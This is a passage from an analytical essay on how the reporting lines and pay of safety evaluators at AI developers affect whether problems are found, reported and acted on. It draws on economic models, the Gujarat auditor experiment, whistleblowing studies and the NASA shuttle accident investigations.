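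Side payments can undo all of this. A trader can offer a risk manager a lucrative career on the trading floor in return for lax supervision. The wider the gap between what the two stand to gain from the risky asset, the more easily she can make such an offer. Paying the risk manager a flat salary removes his own stake in the asset, but it also widens that gap. Safety staff who might later want research jobs are in much the same position as the risk manager.

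Disagreement can be useful even when nobody has a formal veto. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009), in *Optimal Dissent in Organizations*, modelled a decision-maker who chooses projects and an implementer who carries them out and may have different preferences. This difference leads the decision-maker to rely more on objective information and makes her choices more credible to others, but it also reduces the implementer's motivation. An evaluator who disagrees with all her colleagues may therefore improve the team's decisions but be unhappy in her job.

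### A worked comparison

The three-step formula uses the chances that a problem is found, reported and acted on. Tirole's argument is mainly about the chance that it is reported, and the argument about friendly boards is mainly about the chance that it is found.

Suppose, for illustration, that integrated staff find a problem with probability 0.9 but report it with probability only 0.5, because their managers want to release the model. Separate staff know less about the model, so they find the problem with probability 0.6, but they report it with probability 0.9. Decision-makers are then more likely to hear about the problem under separation (0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54) than under integration (0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45).

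Now suppose decision-makers act on 80% of the reports from integrated staff, whom they know and trust, and on 50% of those from separate staff. The totals become 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36 and 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.27, and integration is better.

In general, separation wins if

(r for separate staff ÷ r for integrated staff) × (a for separate staff ÷ a for integrated staff) > f for integrated staff ÷ f for separate staff

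Separation is better only if its gain in reporting, adjusted for any difference in how often decision-makers act on reports, is greater than its loss in finding problems. In this example, separate staff are 1.8 times as likely to report a problem, and integrated staff are 1.5 times as likely to find it. Separation would be better if decision-makers acted on more than two thirds of the separate staff's reports.

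Leaders may have a good reason to listen less to separate staff, so a low value of *a* does not necessarily reflect prejudice against outsiders. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous. Integrated staff correctly report 45 of them, and because they understand the models well, they raise false alarms about only 2% of the 900 safe ones, which is 18. About 71% of their warnings are right. Separate staff correctly report 54 but raise false alarms about 10% of the safe models, which is 90, so only about 38% of their warnings are right. A chief executive who had seen both records would reasonably hesitate more over a warning from the separate team. Knowing less about the model can therefore make it harder for separate staff both to find problems and to persuade others that the problems are real.

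The 0.9 for integrated staff also assumes that they search as hard as they can. If they skip long investigations because they expect trouble over a bad result, as in Bac and Kucuksenel's model, f could fall to 0.6. Their total would then drop from 0.36 to 0.24, below the separate staff's total.

### How well the models fit AI evaluation

Tirole assumes that the owner wants the truth. That holds if the owner is a board or a chief executive who would delay a model after learning it was dangerous. It doesn't hold if the chief executive wants to release the model anyway, and a better reporting line then mostly gives him a clearer account of a danger he will accept. The case for separating evaluators from research leaders therefore depends partly on who receives their findings.

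Tirole's assumption that a supervisor can hide evidence but can't invent it fits only some evaluation work. *A Re-examination of Collusion under Hard and Soft Information* gives experimental results as an example of hard information and subjective assessments as an example of soft. The log of an automated hacking test is hard information, but whether the testers drew out the model's full capabilities, or whether a safeguard would withstand a determined attacker, is largely a matter of judgement. A manager can weaken a judgement without hiding anything, by asking for more cautious wording. Tirole's remedy of paying for bad news also works badly for such judgements, because an evaluator could earn the reward by exaggerating.

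The argument for integration is strongest where knowledge is scarce. Only a few people may know how a new model was trained and where it is likely to behave oddly, and a separate team can't easily hire others with the same knowledge. But evaluators also need access, which a company can order its staff to give. No rule can make an engineer volunteer a suspicion, so the friendly-board argument applies much more to suspicions than to files.

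Tight release schedules reduce testing time more for separate staff than for integrated staff. Suppose that evaluators have three weeks and that a separate team needs one of them to get to know the model. If the company cuts the schedule to two weeks, integrated staff lose a third of their testing time and separate staff lose half. Less testing also produces weaker evidence, and when evidence is weak, even an independent risk manager loses his influence over the trader. If being first to market brings a large reward, the research leader's position also more closely resembles that of a trader whose pay rises steeply with results.

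Competition can also make firms less willing to carry out checks. *Risk Management Failures* (Bouvard and Lee, 2016) models financial firms that race one another for trading opportunities, where risk management costs more when time is short. How much time the firms have depends partly on their own choices about risk management, which can start a race to the bottom. Dropping the checks is then rational for each firm but inefficient for all of them together. If AI developers are in a similar race, changing whom safety staff report to at one company would help only a little, because the chief executive is under the same pressure.

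In the model, the risk manager on the trading floor can block a purchase, but most evaluators, and even OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, can't block a release. A research leader who expects that he can override an objection has much less reason to avoid provoking one. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is closer to the risk manager because he shares the release decision. But a research leader in that role also benefits from a successful release.

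Any evaluator who reports to a manager waiting for the model has a conflict of interest. Complete separation would address this, but it would also make it harder for evaluators to learn what they need from researchers, who have not written down much of the relevant knowledge.

### Integrated work with separate pay

A company could combine integration with separation by having evaluators work alongside researchers from early in a model's training, with the same access, while someone outside research decides their pay, promotion and dismissal. This would keep the informal conversations that help evaluators find problems and remove the research leader's easiest way to punish them for reporting those problems.

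Separate pay is meant to make an evaluator who works alongside engineers more willing to report bad news. If it does, the engineers have more reason to be careful about what they tell her informally, since they care more about what she will do with the information than about who appraises her. This trade-off between reporting and candor is probably milder than it would be for an evaluator outside the team, because she also helps the engineers fix problems and sees them every day.

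| Illustrative design | Found | Reported, if found | Acted on, if reported | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Separate | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Mixed, and researchers still talk freely | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Mixed, but researchers treat evaluators as outsiders | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.29 |

With these numbers, the mixed design is the best of the three if the researchers keep trusting the evaluators, and worse than plain integration if they don't.

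Whoever sets an evaluator's pay has to judge how well she does her job. Someone outside research will find this hard and may ask the people she works with, which would bring the research leader's opinion back into her appraisal. Judging her by the number of problems she finds would reward false alarms. Experienced evaluators from other teams could review her work instead, though they would need enough time and access.

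Separate pay does not remove an evaluator's other incentives. If she owns shares in the company, she gains from a successful launch whoever her manager is. If she hopes to become a researcher, she still has a reason to please the research leader, who could later hire her. A company could make evaluators wait before moving into research, but that would deter some of the technically strong people it most needs to hire.

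Adams and Ferreira also compared companies that have one board with companies that have two, and a developer could divide evaluation work in a similar way. Some safety staff would advise researchers and help them fix problems, while others would judge the finished case for release. Researchers could speak freely to the advisers as long as the advisers didn't pass everything on to the judges. But the judges would miss some of what the advisers know, and the company would need two groups of people with rare skills.

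The mixed design makes most sense for work that depends on judgement and close knowledge of the model, such as deciding whether a safeguard is strong enough. It is less necessary for automated tests with preset scores. A company can send those results directly to someone outside research as soon as the tests finish, so what that person sees depends little on whether the engineers are willing to talk.

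## Experiments and statistical studies of reporting lines and internal reporting

In theory, an evaluator will report more of what she finds if the people whose work she examines don't control her pay. The closest test was an experiment in Gujarat, India, in which economists changed who chose and paid the auditors who measured factory pollution. The results clearly supported the theory. The evidence on company employees is weaker, and some of it contradicts the theory.

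### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

Under a 1996 court order, highly polluting plants in Gujarat must hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollutants in their waste water and smoke, and reports to the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which the researchers worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants during 2009 and 2010.

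The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the plants in the reformed system and paid them from a central fund. The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), while plants under the usual system reported paying 24,000 on average. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat readings got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

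Towards the end of the study, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some plants under the usual system, which the auditors didn't expect. The auditors had reported 7% of plants above the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the repeat readings put 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings, compared with 19% of the repeats, were between 75% and 100% of the limit, the range an auditor would choose if he wanted to pass a plant without arousing suspicion.

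Many of these auditors probably hadn't taken all their measurements, because the usual fee was less than the cost of collecting and analysing the samples. This resembles the deal to stop looking in Bac and Kucuksenel's model. Tirole's model fits less well because it rules out invented evidence, and the Gujarat auditors invented a lot of it.

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The published estimates also allow a rough calculation of how many violations reached the regulator.

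| Pollution readings near the end of the second year | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Over the limit, according to the repeat measurements | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Over the limit, according to the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Violations that the auditors reported, at most | 35% | 86% |

The last row is the auditors' figure divided by the figure from the repeat measurements. This ratio is a maximum because some of the auditors' high readings may come from plants that were within the limit. In the three-step formula for evaluators, it corresponds to the chance that somebody finds a problem and reports it.

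The reform probably didn't work only by attracting more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the plant hadn't chosen or paid it. The change in rules made the same firms in Gujarat much more truthful, although it didn't end false reporting. Some writers on auditing have argued, by contrast, that people closely involved with a client cannot stay impartial whatever the rules.

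Plants in the reformed system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

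Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The regulator's enforcement pattern explains this fairly well. It used its harshest measures (closure warnings and cutting off electricity) in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 1.5 times over the limit, and in more than 70% of cases where a plant was over ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit was unlikely to face these measures after an honest report, so it had little reason to clean up.

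The researchers introduced all the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They expected the changes to depend on one another. An auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers if nobody repeated his measurements, and a reputation for leniency would still bring him business if auditors weren't assigned at random. The researchers cite work by Di Tella and Schargrodsky on hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

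Some separate evidence supports paying auditors for accuracy. Reported pollution in the reformed system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just when the accuracy payments began. But every auditor in that system moved to the new pay at the same time, so something else that happened then could have caused the rise.

Two years is also a short time, and the researchers acknowledge that the people repeating the measurements could eventually have started colluding with the auditors. About 30% of the plants in each group filed no audit report in a typical year, though correcting for this statistically left the main results about the same.

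### Changing who receives the findings

Unlike the Gujarat auditors, who worked for outside firms, internal auditors are employees, like evaluators at an AI developer. The standard advice is for them to report to the board's audit committee. Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, tested this advice in an experiment with 172 experienced internal auditors. The experiment compared reports to the audit committee with reports to management, at different levels of fraud risk.

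The auditors felt more personally threatened when they had to report a high risk to the committee than to management, and they gave the committee lower ratings of fraud risk. The standard advice assumes the opposite. The finding also casts some doubt on Tirole's assumption that the owner wants the truth.

An auditor who tells the board that the company may have a fraud problem can start an investigation, embarrass the managers she works with every day, and look foolish if she is wrong. Telling a manager may only start a conversation. This difference would explain the result even if the committee meant well, but Norman and colleagues also think the committee itself can threaten an auditor's independence. A board has its own reasons to dislike bad news, particularly if it has just assured shareholders that everything is fine.

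Experiments have produced mixed results on whether the reporting line affects internal auditors' judgments. Chacko (2020), in *The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships*, asked experienced internal auditors in the United States and India to assess fraud risk and the company's controls in a prepared case. Some were told to imagine reporting to the chair of the audit committee and others to the chief financial officer. Chacko had predicted that career auditors who reported to the committee chair would be more cautious, but found no significant difference. The reporting line may still matter, since an experiment can miss a modest effect. Some other experiments found internal auditors more lenient toward management in front of the audit committee, while others found them more lenient when management has the main influence over their department.

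Chacko also compared career auditors with people who were spending a short time in internal audit before moving into management, and found that the two groups made similar judgements. Earlier research had mostly found that using internal audit as a training ground has bad effects, and the second group has a reason to please its future colleagues. The result is mildly reassuring about evaluators who hope to become researchers, but the participants only imagined a future boss, which is much less uncomfortable than having one.

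*Internal Auditors' Evaluation of Fraud Factors in Planning an Audit* (2008) reports a more encouraging experiment, in which internal auditors noticed when managers' pay gave them a motive to distort results, raised their assessment of fraud risk and changed their audit plans to match. They also noticed the quality of the audit committee, but their response depended on whether they were examining their own company or carrying out checks for another purpose. Employees can evidently recognise a conflict of interest and search harder because of it. The experiment doesn't show whether they would keep searching after the manager complained.

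Experiments like these can isolate one feature of a reporting line, which is very hard to do in a real company. But participants don't risk a job or a friendship, and the people with the most to lose in real life may depart furthest from their answers. I therefore think the experiments give reason to doubt that reporting to a board makes employees candid, but are fairly weak evidence that it makes them less candid.

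### Risk managers in banks and analysts at rating agencies

Bank data cover real jobs and losses, but unlike in an experiment, no researcher assigned the reporting lines at random. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) collected information by hand on how the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) organised their risk management. They used it to build an index of how strong and independent each company's risk managers were.

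Companies that scored high in 2006, before the financial crisis, had less exposure to large losses in 2007 and 2008. Ellul and Yerramilli also found that companies with higher scores took less risk overall from 2000 to 2008, after allowing for size, profitability, corporate governance and how strongly the chief executive's pay depended on performance. In the later published version, which covers 1995 to 2010, companies with higher scores also earned a higher return on their assets, and during the crisis they had fewer bad loans.

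If a bank appoints strong risk managers because it is already cautious, the appointment isn't what keeps it safe. The researchers dealt with part of this problem by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between banks. They also tested whether changes in risk were causing changes in the index. A new chief executive who cuts risk and strengthens risk management could still produce the same pattern.

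The index also combines risk managers' strength with their independence. A bank can score well because its risk managers are senior and well resourced, because they are separate from the traders, or both. The results are therefore better evidence for giving risk managers more power in general than for having them report to any particular person or body. The higher-scoring banks also earned more, which is evidence against the idea that independent risk managers protect a bank only by making it miss profitable business.

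Griffin and Tang, whose work Duflo and colleagues summarise, studied a credit rating agency in which two teams judged the same kind of complex debt. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the more business-oriented ratings team, and the size of the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. Commercial pressure probably had some effect, because the team closer to the business was also the more generous one, though the surveillance team may instead have had better methods or more information.

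They summarise a second study, in which Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that a company-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave to the same companies. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Both studies fit the Gujarat result that assessors lean towards whoever pays them, though neither involved random assignment.

### Who speaks up through an internal channel

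Assessors are paid to find problems, whereas internal whistleblowers have usually volunteered for an unpleasant task. Researchers have studied internal whistleblowing mostly by asking people what they would do. Lower-level employees may be more willing to use a reporting channel run by an outside company than one run in-house, though experiments disagree on this. An outside channel may also make them less likely to leave reporting to colleagues who saw the same thing.

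*Bridging the Chasm Between Intentions and Behaviors* (2021) describes a "deep chasm" between intending to report and reporting. People imagine reporting as a matter of principle, but when they face the decision they also have to think about next week's meeting with the person they would accuse. Experiments on intentions are therefore better for comparing two reporting channels than for predicting how many people will use either.

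In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports to more than 1,000 listed US companies, using data from NAVEX, the largest provider of internal hotlines. Listed US companies have had to offer an internal system for reporting accounting concerns since 2002, but only 0.7% of the reports were about accounting or finance. Most (54.9%) were about matters such as harassment and discrimination, 15.7% were about business integrity, including bribery and conflicts of interest, 11.8% were about misuse of company assets, and 8.1% were about safety at work.

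Companies with more internal reports later faced fewer government fines and material lawsuits, and paid smaller amounts, even though a company with more wrongdoing has more to report. Stubben and Welch suggest that internal reports let managers fix problems before they become expensive. That is plausible, but companies whose employees trust them enough to report problems may also be better run in other ways. The researchers couldn't read the text of the reports, so they couldn't check whether a manager's response to a particular warning prevented a fine.

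Their result makes it harder to interpret a hotline that receives few or no reports, because the company might have no problems or its employees might expect nothing good to come of reporting. NAVEX's *2025 Whistleblowing and Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2025) gives a rough idea of normal use. More than 4,000 organisations with nearly 70 million employees recorded 2.15 million reports in 2024, or about three for every 100 employees. This rate is somewhat too high to use as a benchmark because NAVEX counted only organisations that received at least ten reports.

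At that rate, an AI developer with 5,000 employees would receive about 150 reports a year. If they followed the pattern that Stubben and Welch found, more than 80 would be about personnel matters. Whoever opened a warning about a dangerous model would need to recognise its importance among the other reports. NAVEX (2026) also found that organisations took longer to close cases as the number of reports rose, but a warning about a model that goes on sale in a week needs to be dealt with before then.

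### What happened to thirty whistleblowers

Hotline records show how many people report, but not what happens to them afterwards. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) tried to trace this for famous cases. They drew 30 whistleblowers at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and by the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. The researchers spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work.

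Half of the whistleblowers first reported internally and half went outside. By their last report, at least 83% had gone outside. Employers or others retaliated against 57% to 67% of them; the range reflects cases where the sources were unclear. The most common form was harassment (27% to 37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20% to 30%), and at least four people received death threats. Reporting damaged the careers of 43% to 57%. It helped 17% to 30%, including Erin Brockovich, who received $2.5 million after exposing water pollution by a California utility.

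Beri and Baker included only people whose reports eventually succeeded and whose stories were well known enough to reach a list, so these figures can't be the odds facing an ordinary employee. Retaliation makes a better story, so it is probably more common on such lists than among whistleblowers in general. Their sample would leave out both an engineer whose manager thanked her and fixed the problem and one who lost her job and achieved nothing.

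The sample is also small. In half of the 30 cases, the whistleblower reported internally first, but even if these were a random sample of all whistleblowers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 68%. 43% of the cases concern governments, including three at the US National Security Agency, where reporting externally has very different consequences than at a software company.

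The study is more useful for explaining why people hesitate to report. Fear of retaliation discouraged at least 43% of these whistleblowers, but at least 47% faced social pressure, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act. A rule against dismissal helps with the first problem but does little for the other two. At least 87% seemed to have a moral motive, which fits Kofman and Lawarree's assumption that some people will report whatever the consequences for themselves. Because the study covers only people who reported, it can't be used to estimate what proportion of employees would do so.

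Wallmeier's review of experiments, cited by Beri and Baker, found that people are more likely to report wrongdoing when they are offered a reward, but that the evidence conflicts on whether rewards weaken moral motives. In Beri and Baker's own sample, financial motives played some part in 27% of cases, although only four people had used a procedure that could have paid them. Stubben and Welch found that accounting concerns made up a smaller share of internal reports after the United States began paying external whistleblowers in 2010, which may be a side effect of the payments.

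### Why 75% and 95% do not give a risk

*Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) gives two percentages that seem to answer more directly whether internal reporting is dangerous. It was published by AIWI, which campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. According to AIWI, 75% of people in successful cases at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2021 had first reported internally, as had 95% of those in the retaliation cases that the SEC has documented. AIWI links the second figure to a warning from the National Whistleblower Center, which urges insiders to be very cautious about internal channels.

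The 95% is the chance that someone who suffered retaliation had first reported internally, not the chance that an internal reporter will suffer retaliation. Similarly, most people injured in car accidents were probably within a few miles of home, but mainly because people do so much of their driving there.

Turning the figure round requires two more numbers. Let s be the share of retaliation victims who first reported internally, p the share of all whistleblowers who did so, and R the overall rate of retaliation. Then

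risk for people who start internally = s × R ÷ p

risk for people who start outside = (1 − s) × R ÷ (1 − p)

AIWI's figures give s = 0.95 and might seem to give p = 0.75, but they don't give R. The table holds s at 0.95 and varies p and R.

| Share starting internally (p) | Overall retaliation rate (R) | Risk if starting internally | Risk if starting outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 10% | 12.7% | 2% |
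| 75% | 60% | 76% | 12% |
| 95% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 99% | 10% | 9.6% | 50% |

If p is 75%, starting internally is about 6.3 times as risky as starting outside, whatever the overall rate. If p is 95%, the two routes are equally risky, and if p is 99%, starting outside is about five times as risky. The conclusion depends almost completely on p, and 75% is a poor estimate because it describes only successful cases. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year, and 47 people received awards, according to figures that Beri and Baker quote.

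The real value of p could easily be higher than 75%. The organisations in NAVEX's data alone recorded 2.15 million internal reports in 2024, compared with the 25,000 tips to the SEC, which would put p at about 99%. That is not a serious estimate for securities fraud either, because most of the internal reports concerned matters that no securities regulator would handle. But it shows how much the estimate can change when the count includes people who reported internally and went no further.

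The phrase "first reported internally" also doesn't show whether an employee had reported externally before she was dismissed. An employee who told her manager in March, went to the SEC in June and lost her job in July would be counted in the 95%, even though the report to the SEC may have caused her dismissal. This could be common, since many people in Beri and Baker's sample who first reported internally later reported externally.

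Even a correct comparison of retaliation against internal reporters and people who go straight to a regulator wouldn't show that the choice of channel caused the difference. There is reason to expect internal reporters to suffer more, since an employer can't retaliate against someone it can't identify. But people who go straight to a regulator may also have stronger evidence, or may already have left the company. To measure the risk properly, a researcher would have to follow employees with similar concerns from the first time they spoke up, including those whose complaints led to nothing.

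### What carries over to AI developers

None of these studies took place at an AI developer. The Gujarat experiment deserves the most weight because it randomized real auditors' incentives and checked the accuracy of their reports. However, its auditors worked in very different conditions from an internal evaluation team. They were outsiders who used agreed measurement methods, and a regulator with the power to close a plant read their results.

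Parts of the reform would still be fairly easy to copy. Before release, a developer could have people outside the original team repeat a randomly chosen fifth of its automated tests. This would increase the computing needed for automated testing by roughly a fifth. It would catch an evaluator who skipped one of the chosen tests or left out a bad result from it, and evaluators would know in advance, as the Gujarat auditors did, that their work might be checked.

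A disagreement between two teams would be harder to interpret than it was in Gujarat, though. If the second team gets a model to complete a hacking task and the first team didn't, the first team may have been dishonest, or it may have written worse prompts. Paying evaluators to match the result of a repeat test could encourage both teams to use the same weak method. Some judgements, such as whether a safeguard would stop a determined attacker, may have no accepted answer to compare with.

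Random assignment works less well at a company that releases only a few major models a year, and the evaluator who knows a model best may be the one who worked on the previous version. Duflo and colleagues expected a similar problem in financial auditing, where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, and suggested assigning auditors for longer than a year. An AI developer could also use longer assignments and let someone outside research choose the evaluators. The evaluators would have time to learn from the researchers, and the research leader could not pick a lenient team.

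The Gujarat auditors' fee had to be high enough to cover the work, and AI evaluators probably need adequate resources for much the same reason. An auditor paid 24,000 rupees for sampling that cost 40,000 had a reason to invent readings even if no plant ever threatened him. An evaluator given three days for a test that needs ten is unlikely to make up results, but she may have to call an inadequate test adequate, even if her pay is independent.

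The experiments with internal auditors suggest a risk in a simpler reform, in which evaluators keep the same managers but send their reports to a board. If Norman and colleagues are right, some evaluators would soften their findings because the board is more powerful. A developer could reduce this risk by sending the board every result in a standard form, so that reporting a worrying result is routine and doesn't look like an accusation.

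Statistical studies like those of banks will be harder to do for AI developers. Ellul and Yerramilli had many years of data on 74 companies, whereas Stelling and colleagues found only twelve AI developers with published frameworks to compare, and these developers often change their structures. A developer could learn more from an internal experiment. For example, it could randomly choose which evaluations a second team repeats and record what the first team missed.

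Research on hotlines and whistleblowers applies least well to AI developers where it depends on anonymity. At a bank with 50,000 staff, hundreds of employees might have seen a bribe, so one who reports it anonymously is hard to identify. If five people ran a test on an unreleased model, an anonymous complaint about that test has only five likely sources. Anthropic uses NAVEX's system for anonymous reports under its safety policy, according to AIWI, but no software can stop colleagues from narrowing down the source in this way.

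AIWI wants developers to publish how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous, how often reporters suffer retaliation and how satisfied reporters are with the process. In December 2025, Anthropic committed to monitoring its reporting system and having it reviewed internally and externally, though AIWI had no details of what it would measure. The number of reports would be the easiest of these figures to publish but also to misread, since a low number could mean either that the company is safe or that its employees are afraid to report problems. Anonymity and retaliation rates would help distinguish the two, provided the company also questioned employees who had seen something worrying and decided not to report it.

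## What accident investigations found about safety staff under production managers

Three groups of investigators criticised arrangements in which safety staff reported through managers responsible for production. Two of the groups investigated NASA, the US space agency, after it lost space shuttles in 1986 and 2003, so the second could check what had happened to the first one's remedy. The third, a later panel, studied Boeing employees who certify the company's own aircraft. Unlike participants in an experiment, the people whom accident investigators study had real launch dates to meet, and investigators can also read their memos and question their managers.

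### Challenger

The shuttle Challenger broke apart just over a minute after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets, past the rubber O-rings that should have sealed it. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, heard many hours of testimony before its members realised that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. The day before the launch, Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had held a teleconference with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw them, and nobody had invited any of the safety staff.

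At NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, the director of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who was in charge of developing Shuttle hardware. At Kennedy Space Center, most safety and quality offices reported to supervisors responsible for preparing the Shuttle for flight. The chief engineer at headquarters had overall responsibility for safety but only 20 staff. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the Shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. The Rogers Commission concluded that the safety and quality staff at Marshall and Kennedy lacked independence, and that staff cuts at Marshall made this worse.

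The safety staff had missed the problem. In the first nine Shuttle flights, NASA found only one O-ring fault in this type of joint. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, which was Challenger's last, more than half the missions had O-ring erosion or leaking gas. Nobody had put the data together, though Marshall's quality director, Wiley Bunn, told the Commission that his office had them and that doing so would have made the pattern obvious.

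Warnings also failed to reach higher-level managers. In 1983, NASA stopped requiring its centres to report most flight safety problems and trends to the Shuttle programme's managers at Johnson Space Center. Johnson's own director of safety had proposed the change and later said it was an attempt to streamline the system, but the Commission found the reasons for it hard to understand. After serious O-ring damage in 1985, Marshall placed a launch constraint on the next six flights, which meant the problem was serious enough to justify not launching. Nobody told the managers above Marshall about the constraint, although the rules required it.

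The Commission's chapter on safety staff doesn't describe any production manager ordering them to drop a finding. The case against having safety staff report to the engineering directorate is an inference that a better-staffed office outside it would probably have looked harder for problems. That is plausible, but the staff cuts alone could explain much of what went wrong, and the reporting line can't easily explain why a safety director asked to receive fewer reports.

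### What became of the 1986 remedy

The Rogers Commission recommended a new safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator. The office would have direct authority over safety work throughout the agency, enough staff, and independence from the programmes it checked. NASA created a headquarters office in July 1986 but did not give it direct authority. The safety staff at the space centres still depended on the programmes for funding.

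In 1990, the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that safety offices at NASA's centres got most of their funds from the activities they oversaw. It recommended central funding, which NASA never introduced. Congress had made NASA set up separate safety offices after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, but their funding stayed tied to the programmes then too.

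The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) examines the loss of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its way back to Earth in February 2003, killing seven people, because a piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing during launch. The Board found that the Shuttle programme "bought" safety services from the space centres, so the programme's budget determined how much checking it received. In the Board's words, programmes "sustain the very livelihoods of the safety experts hired to oversee them". The Board had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation, given what the Rogers Commission had recommended after the Challenger accident.

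One manager at Johnson represented the centre, the Shuttle programme and headquarters across four roles. He also organised the safety review before each launch, so he had to give an independent assessment of his own work.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing, and programme managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the images most likely to prove it. They estimated the damage with a computer model, although the foam that had hit the wing was about 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. They presented their findings in a 40-minute briefing, but the managers running the mission heard only a three-minute version.

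Safety staff took part in all the main groups that discussed the foam but were largely silent. The Board blamed this mostly on their lack of resources and expertise independent of the programme. When they disagreed with the programme, it almost always had more information and more people to analyse it. An evaluator who has to ask a research leader for computing power is in a similar position, because the dispute may be decided before she can gather the evidence she needs.

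### A separate safety office that still failed

NASA had a formally separate safety function when it lost Columbia. The headquarters safety office set policy for the whole agency, monitored unusual events, and signed the certificate that a shuttle was ready to fly. But it didn't run the safety staff at the centres, and it learned of safety concerns through the review organised by the manager with four roles.

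The headquarters office was also too detached from the engineers. The Board found that NASA had separated the people who analysed system-wide hazards from mainstream engineering, and that they had too little influence to affect the shuttle's design. Economists' models of separation predict this kind of loss.

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel was even more independent but did no better. Congress created it after the 1967 fire to advise NASA from outside the programmes. The Rogers Commission found no sign that the panel had ever examined the booster joints. In 1996, the panel reviewed a contract that moved much of the Shuttle's safety work to a private company, and concluded that the changes hadn't created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another review team warned that cost-cutting was weakening NASA's control of risk. The panel was probably too small and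 covered too broad a subject for its independence to be of much use.

The office and the panel both had some independence, but the office lacked authority over staff and the panel lacked detailed knowledge. Their failures are consistent with evidence from US banks, where higher scores on an index of risk managers' strength and independence were associated with lower risk.

### Who may grant an exception

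After the Columbia accident, the Board recommended that NASA give headquarters direct authority over all the Shuttle's safety staff and a separate budget for them. It also recommended a new technical authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or cost. This authority would set the technical standards, decide which events counted as abnormal, verify independently that a shuttle was ready to launch, and be the only body that could grant waivers.

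A waiver let NASA fly with a component that didn't meet its safety rules. The Shuttle had 4,222 listed hazards that could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and about three quarters of them had waivers. NASA had left more than 36% of these waivers unreviewed for ten years. The programme that wanted to fly also granted the waivers. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Board, according to Warwick.

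The Board took the idea partly from the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, where the engineers who own the technical requirements are responsible for safety. These engineers work inside the programme and know the technology as well as anyone, but they are independent of the managers responsible for cost and schedule. A manager who wants an exception to a requirement has to ask them for it.

AI developers also make exceptions. OpenAI's leadership, for example, can accept a remaining risk without the Safety Advisory Group's agreement. The investigation board's proposal would move that power to technical staff with no stake in the release date. These staff could still know the researchers, so the proposal would keep much of the knowledge that a separate evaluation team might lose. But they would have to be senior enough to refuse a chief executive, and somebody would still have to appoint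 them.

NASA's March 2004 plan described a new Engineering and Safety Center that drew on experts from across the country and carried out independent tests, analysis and reviews. The centre supplied some of the expertise that safety staff had lacked during Columbia's flight. A technical authority was a bigger change, because the programme would no longer control its own waivers. It would need the authority's approval for them, which is a much stronger check than a review.

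### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, lets some employees of manufacturers do part of its certification work. More than 1,000 people at Boeing do this, for example by approving designs, witnessing tests and inspecting parts. The law requires them to be independent of Boeing when they act for the FAA, but Boeing pays them. They are probably the closest parallel in these cases to evaluators at an AI developer, because their findings can delay a product that their employer wants to sell.

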